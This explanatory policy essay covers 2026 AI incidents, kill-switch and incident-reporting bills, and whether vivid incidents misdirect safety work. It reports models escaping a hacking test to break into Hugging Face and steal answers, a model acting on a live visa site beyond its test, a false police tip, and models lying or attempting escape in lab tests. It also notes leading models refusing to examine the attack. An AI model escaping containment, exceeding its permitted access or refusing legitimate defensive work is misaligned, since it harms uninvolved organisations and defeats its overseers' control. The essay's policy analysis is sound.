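In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On July 23 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the secretary of homeland security order developers to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's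 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026).

Moran had introduced a bill on AI incident reporting in late June, before the attack, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The government had also forced one developer to withdraw two models that month, so the kill switch bill would partly have given an existing practice a legal basis. The attack gave the bill's sponsors a much better example than the Fable 5 bypass, because it had a victim and no human attacker.

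The attack didn't quickly lead to a law. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) said in September that the chance of passing AI safety legislation before the election might be remote. Republican Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions and planned a Senate investigation. Without the attack, there would probably still have been AI safety bills that summer, but fewer members would have been asking about models that act on their own.

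In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. It is hard to say how much AI contributed, because voters who dislike it can still choose a candidate for other reasons. In June the German Marshall Fund cited polling in which nearly twice as many voters had a negative view of AI as a positive one, and CSIS noted that political groups were spending millions of dollars on the midterms because of what was at stake for the AI industry.

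The party that doesn't hold the presidency usually gains seats in a midterm election, so Democrats would probably have gained seats without AI as an issue. Security incidents seem to have mattered less than other worries about AI. Candidates from both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues had found that lost jobs and children's use of chatbots were the subjects most likely to move people to act.

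The election may still affect AI law more than any incident so far has, because it changed who decides what Congress votes on. Before the election, the Center for American Progress urged the next Congress to hold hearings on the Fable 5 controls and the limited release of GPT-5.6 if the current one would not. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Any new law would need Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

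## Whether vivid incidents misdirect safety work

After the Hugging Face attack, members of Congress introduced bills about models that act on their own. Some people worry that money, research and official attention follow whatever journalists report. Governments and companies would then neglect dangers that have no precedent, as well as harms that build up slowly, affect many people slightly or can't be traced to an AI system.

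Suppose one kind of failure happens 100 times a year and the press reports 90 of them, while another happens 1,000 times a year and the press reports 10. Each failure costs $1 million. A government that divided its safety budget in proportion to press reports would spend 90 percent of it on the first kind, which causes about 9 percent of the damage. It would spend nothing on kinds of failure that haven't happened yet. Dividing the budget in proportion to damage wouldn't be ideal either, because some harms are much cheaper to prevent than others.

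### Signs in laws and budgets

Official priorities in 2026 partly support the worry that vivid incidents misdirect safety work. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the government focused on testing models before release. Toner (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, calls this an enormous blind spot, because developers use their most advanced models internally before the public sees them. Toner runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board.

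The July attack came from this gap. OpenAI researchers had given two models, one of them unreleased, a set of hacking problems, and the models broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers. The gap became widely known only after this vivid incident, so incidents can correct official priorities as well as distort them.

Legislators then turned to the most recent incident. Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes an attempt to add rules on containing models to a pending House bill. In September two other House members introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the standards agency NIST write guidance on securing AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

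A danger without precedent can still get attention. IAPP relayed a report that Senators Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were working on an AI safety bill largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned with a warning that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. But a resignation is also a dramatic event involving a named person, so this case may show only that an event doesn't have to be an accident to draw attention.

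There is much less evidence about money. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of safety budgets or research agendas before and after a well-known AI incident. A related complaint is that warnings about extinction, which multiplied in the spring of 2023, take funds from work on present harms such as biased algorithms. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, about four times as much per year. These grants involve only one funder and one charity, so they can't show whether the complaint is true in general, and the foundation may have made its decision before the warnings multiplied.

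### Warnings of extinction and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe make the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that what the groups read would differ in content but not style.

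Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of reading about catastrophe. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses across the three experiments.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
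|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in May fits the complaint, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The June experiment had more participants and found a small rise, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall as large as May's is unlikely. Across the experiments, participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe.

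These results are good evidence that a person can become more worried about one danger without becoming less worried about another. An agency's budget is limited, though, and if it hires ten specialists in runaway models, it can't spend the same money on people who check benefits software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Their argument and Hoes and Gilardi's findings could both be right, since Hoes and Gilardi questioned individuals, not institutions.

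The experiments also used headlines that warned of a future threat, and a report of an actual break-in may affect people differently. A more direct test would give half the participants a story about the Hugging Face attack and ask everyone to divide a fixed sum among several AI dangers.

### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people hope vivid incidents will direct safety work to the right place. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that some AI security experts had long expected that only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would move policymakers. Peter Wallich, who used to work for Britain's AI Security Institute, said of the Hugging Face attack, "I consider this a clear warning shot." Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University doubted that the attack alone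 would bring regulation, but thought Mythos and the attack together made the trend hard to miss.

*Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that early arguments about AI safety often assumed no useful warning would come before a catastrophe. It argues that this assumption is weaker now, partly because AI's abilities are so uneven, and that almost nobody is preparing to use a warning if one comes.

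Sceptics answer that a useful warning has to meet many conditions at once. The table lists seven, with a judgement on whether the Hugging Face attack met them.

| Condition | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| It comes early enough for governments to act | Yes, as far as anyone can tell |
| People feel its effects | Barely, since it injured nobody |
| It happens suddenly | Yes |
| It surprises people | Yes for much of the public, no for many developers |
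| People blame AI for it | Yes, OpenAI identified its own models within days |
| It turns people against further AI development | Only some of them |
| A remedy is ready | Partly, in the reporting bill from June |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, which is serious for the company but which the public would not notice. Toner wrote that developers had long expected such an event.

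The sixth condition may be the hardest to meet. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need unrestricted open models, because the leading American models had refused to examine the attack and the company had turned to a Chinese one. People can see the same break-in as a reason to slow AI development or to build better AI for defence, as happened after the 2025 espionage campaign.

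If each of the seven conditions had an 80 percent chance of being met and they were independent, all seven would be met about 21 percent of the time. That probably exaggerates the difficulty. The conditions tend to occur together, since a disaster that hurts many people is also likely to be sudden and surprising. They also aren't all necessary, as the government restricted Fable 5 over a bypass with no known victims. The conditions are better for judging whether an event will lead to lasting limits on AI development, which many of the sceptics want, than whether it will lead to any action at all.

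The July attack drew a limited response. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), a new White House task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and within days three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on preparing for them. The applications did no known damage, so the speed of the reaction was probably partly due to the Hugging Face attack in July.

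*Warning shots*, an essay from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians will act without a disaster once they understand that AI threatens them personally. Its main precedent is nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. But the governments that understood it first responded by building the bomb. The example supports the claim that officials can take an unprecedented danger seriously, but it gives little reason to expect restraint.

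### Habituation and overreaction

People may also get used to warnings. *Will there be warning shots?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying a book that calls for a halt to developing superintelligent AI, argues that each slightly bolder escape attempt by an AI will seem like an old story. According to the page, people once expected the world to take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and the page describes the general reaction as "a collective shrug".

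Habituation becomes a mistake when people compare each incident only with the one before. If each incident in a series of ten were 30 percent worse than the last, the tenth would be more than ten times as bad as the first, although no single increase would look dramatic.

The events of 2026 are a partial counterexample to habituation. The Hugging Face attack became a major story despite years of laboratory demonstrations, perhaps because the victim was an uninvolved company. Officials also stayed interested as similar cases accumulated. In September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) noted in *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and the White House demanded disclosure the following month. However, a few months is too short to test for habituation, and officials' jobs require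 them to keep paying attention.

Others have the opposite fear, that one disaster will produce badly designed rules. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to them. Some officials had already wanted to do so, and the attacks gave them an excuse. Restricting open models after the Hugging Face attack could be a similar misstep. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Kahn and Forlini that governments were more likely to restrict such models than to encourage them, and would then have to help defend the organisations that had lost access to them. A ban on powerful open models would have taken away the tool Hugging Face used to investigate the intrusion, and would not have stopped the attack, which came from a company that keeps its models closed.

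Overreaction can follow neglect. A government that does nothing for years has no tested proposal when a crisis arrives, and may adopt whatever it can do quickly. The Fable 5 controls look like an example. Drafting and testing rules before a crisis would reduce both risks.

### Replacing anecdotes with counts

Kuran and Sunstein proposed shielding officials from public alarm and creating a scientific database that anyone could consult to compare risks. Such a database would need reliable figures. For AI, the most obvious source is incident reports, which several governments now require or invite.

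| Scheme | What developers report | Who receives the reports | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Serious incidents, including deaths and breaches of fundamental rights | National authorities | Most high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The European AI Office | Enforcement powers from August 2026 |
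| California's SB 53 | Certain injuries and catastrophes, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade human oversight, among others | The Commerce Department, within seven days | A bill |
| US guidance of October 2026 | Models that break through their operators' controls, and near misses | NIST, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency | Voluntary |

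The European dates come from Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, and the bill's terms come from PYMNTS. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about the most serious cases within 48 hours. New York and Illinois laws define a reportable incident exactly as California's does.

Of the schemes discussed here, only Europe's targets harms that attract little attention. Its high-risk uses include hiring and decisions on public benefits, where a faulty system can wrong thousands of people without producing a news story. The EU postponed the duties covering these uses, while its powers over general-purpose models went ahead. Vivid incidents may have played no part in this apparent misdirection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters defended the postponement as simplification and a boost to competitiveness,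 and argues that it only bought time.

### What the reports would leave out

The American laws set a high threshold for reporting. California's covers four categories of incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

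Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face attack arguably met none of the four definitions. Nobody knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing, and the damage was far from catastrophic. A regulator often needs an investigation to establish such facts, so the law requires a report only after a company has answered the questions the report is supposed to help answer. Companies also would not have to report a prompt injection that leaked a customer's files, or a fraud like the one at Arup.

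Merken and Scarcella found no general duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour in the United States. Federal law requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days, but only if they judge it material to investors. The public learned about the Hugging Face attack because both companies chose to disclose it.

Companies also can't report what they haven't noticed. Hoefer describes a false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police in July and that Anthropic didn't detect until late September. Candid reports also carry a legal risk, since anyone suing the company could use an account of what engineers knew and when. Employees could fill some of the gaps. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public submit reports confidentially, but *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for not protecting employees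 who do so from losing their jobs. The bill would also override the three state laws.

Even complete incident reports wouldn't show how often incidents happen relative to use. Suppose one developer reports 20 incidents in a year and another reports 5. If the first ran 10 million agent sessions and the second ran 100,000, the first had 2 incidents per million sessions and the second had 50. Arnold and Llerena write that current laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, so a regulator couldn't make this calculation. Adding the number of sessions would help, but regulators would also need to know what share of sessions each company checks, because closer monitoring finds more incidents.

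Secrecy limits how much incident counts can correct public beliefs. Californians can't obtain the reports through records requests, according to CalMatters (2025), and even the versions that legislators and the governor see may have details removed. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, and the first is due on January 1, 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A yearly summary can't correct a misleading story in the week it spreads, and the first one could be almost empty because the threshold is so high. Readers might then conclude that little went wrong in 2026.

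Some secrecy is worth having because it can encourage people to report errors, which is why pilots can report theirs in confidence. Officials could keep individual reports private and still publish monthly totals by type of failure, along with how much the systems were used. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine reports, and they want regulators to have the power to investigate when a summary isn't enough.

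Better reporting would help less with a danger that has never caused harm. The federal guidance calls for reporting near misses, which can reveal a weakness before it causes an accident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes a framework for tracking signs that AI systems are escaping human control and telling policymakers about them. Both approaches help only with failures that give advance signs. For other failures, officials have to rely on tests and arguments about how the systems work, as specialists did with prompt injection.

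Slow and scattered harms need a different method, because they may never produce an event to report. SB 53 covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and CalMatters notes that it leaves out government systems that score people and can cause them to be denied services. A state could instead choose 1,000 automated benefits decisions at random each year and have caseworkers redo them. If 30 proved wrong, the state would know that the error rate was about 3 percent, give or take 1 point, even if nobody had complained.
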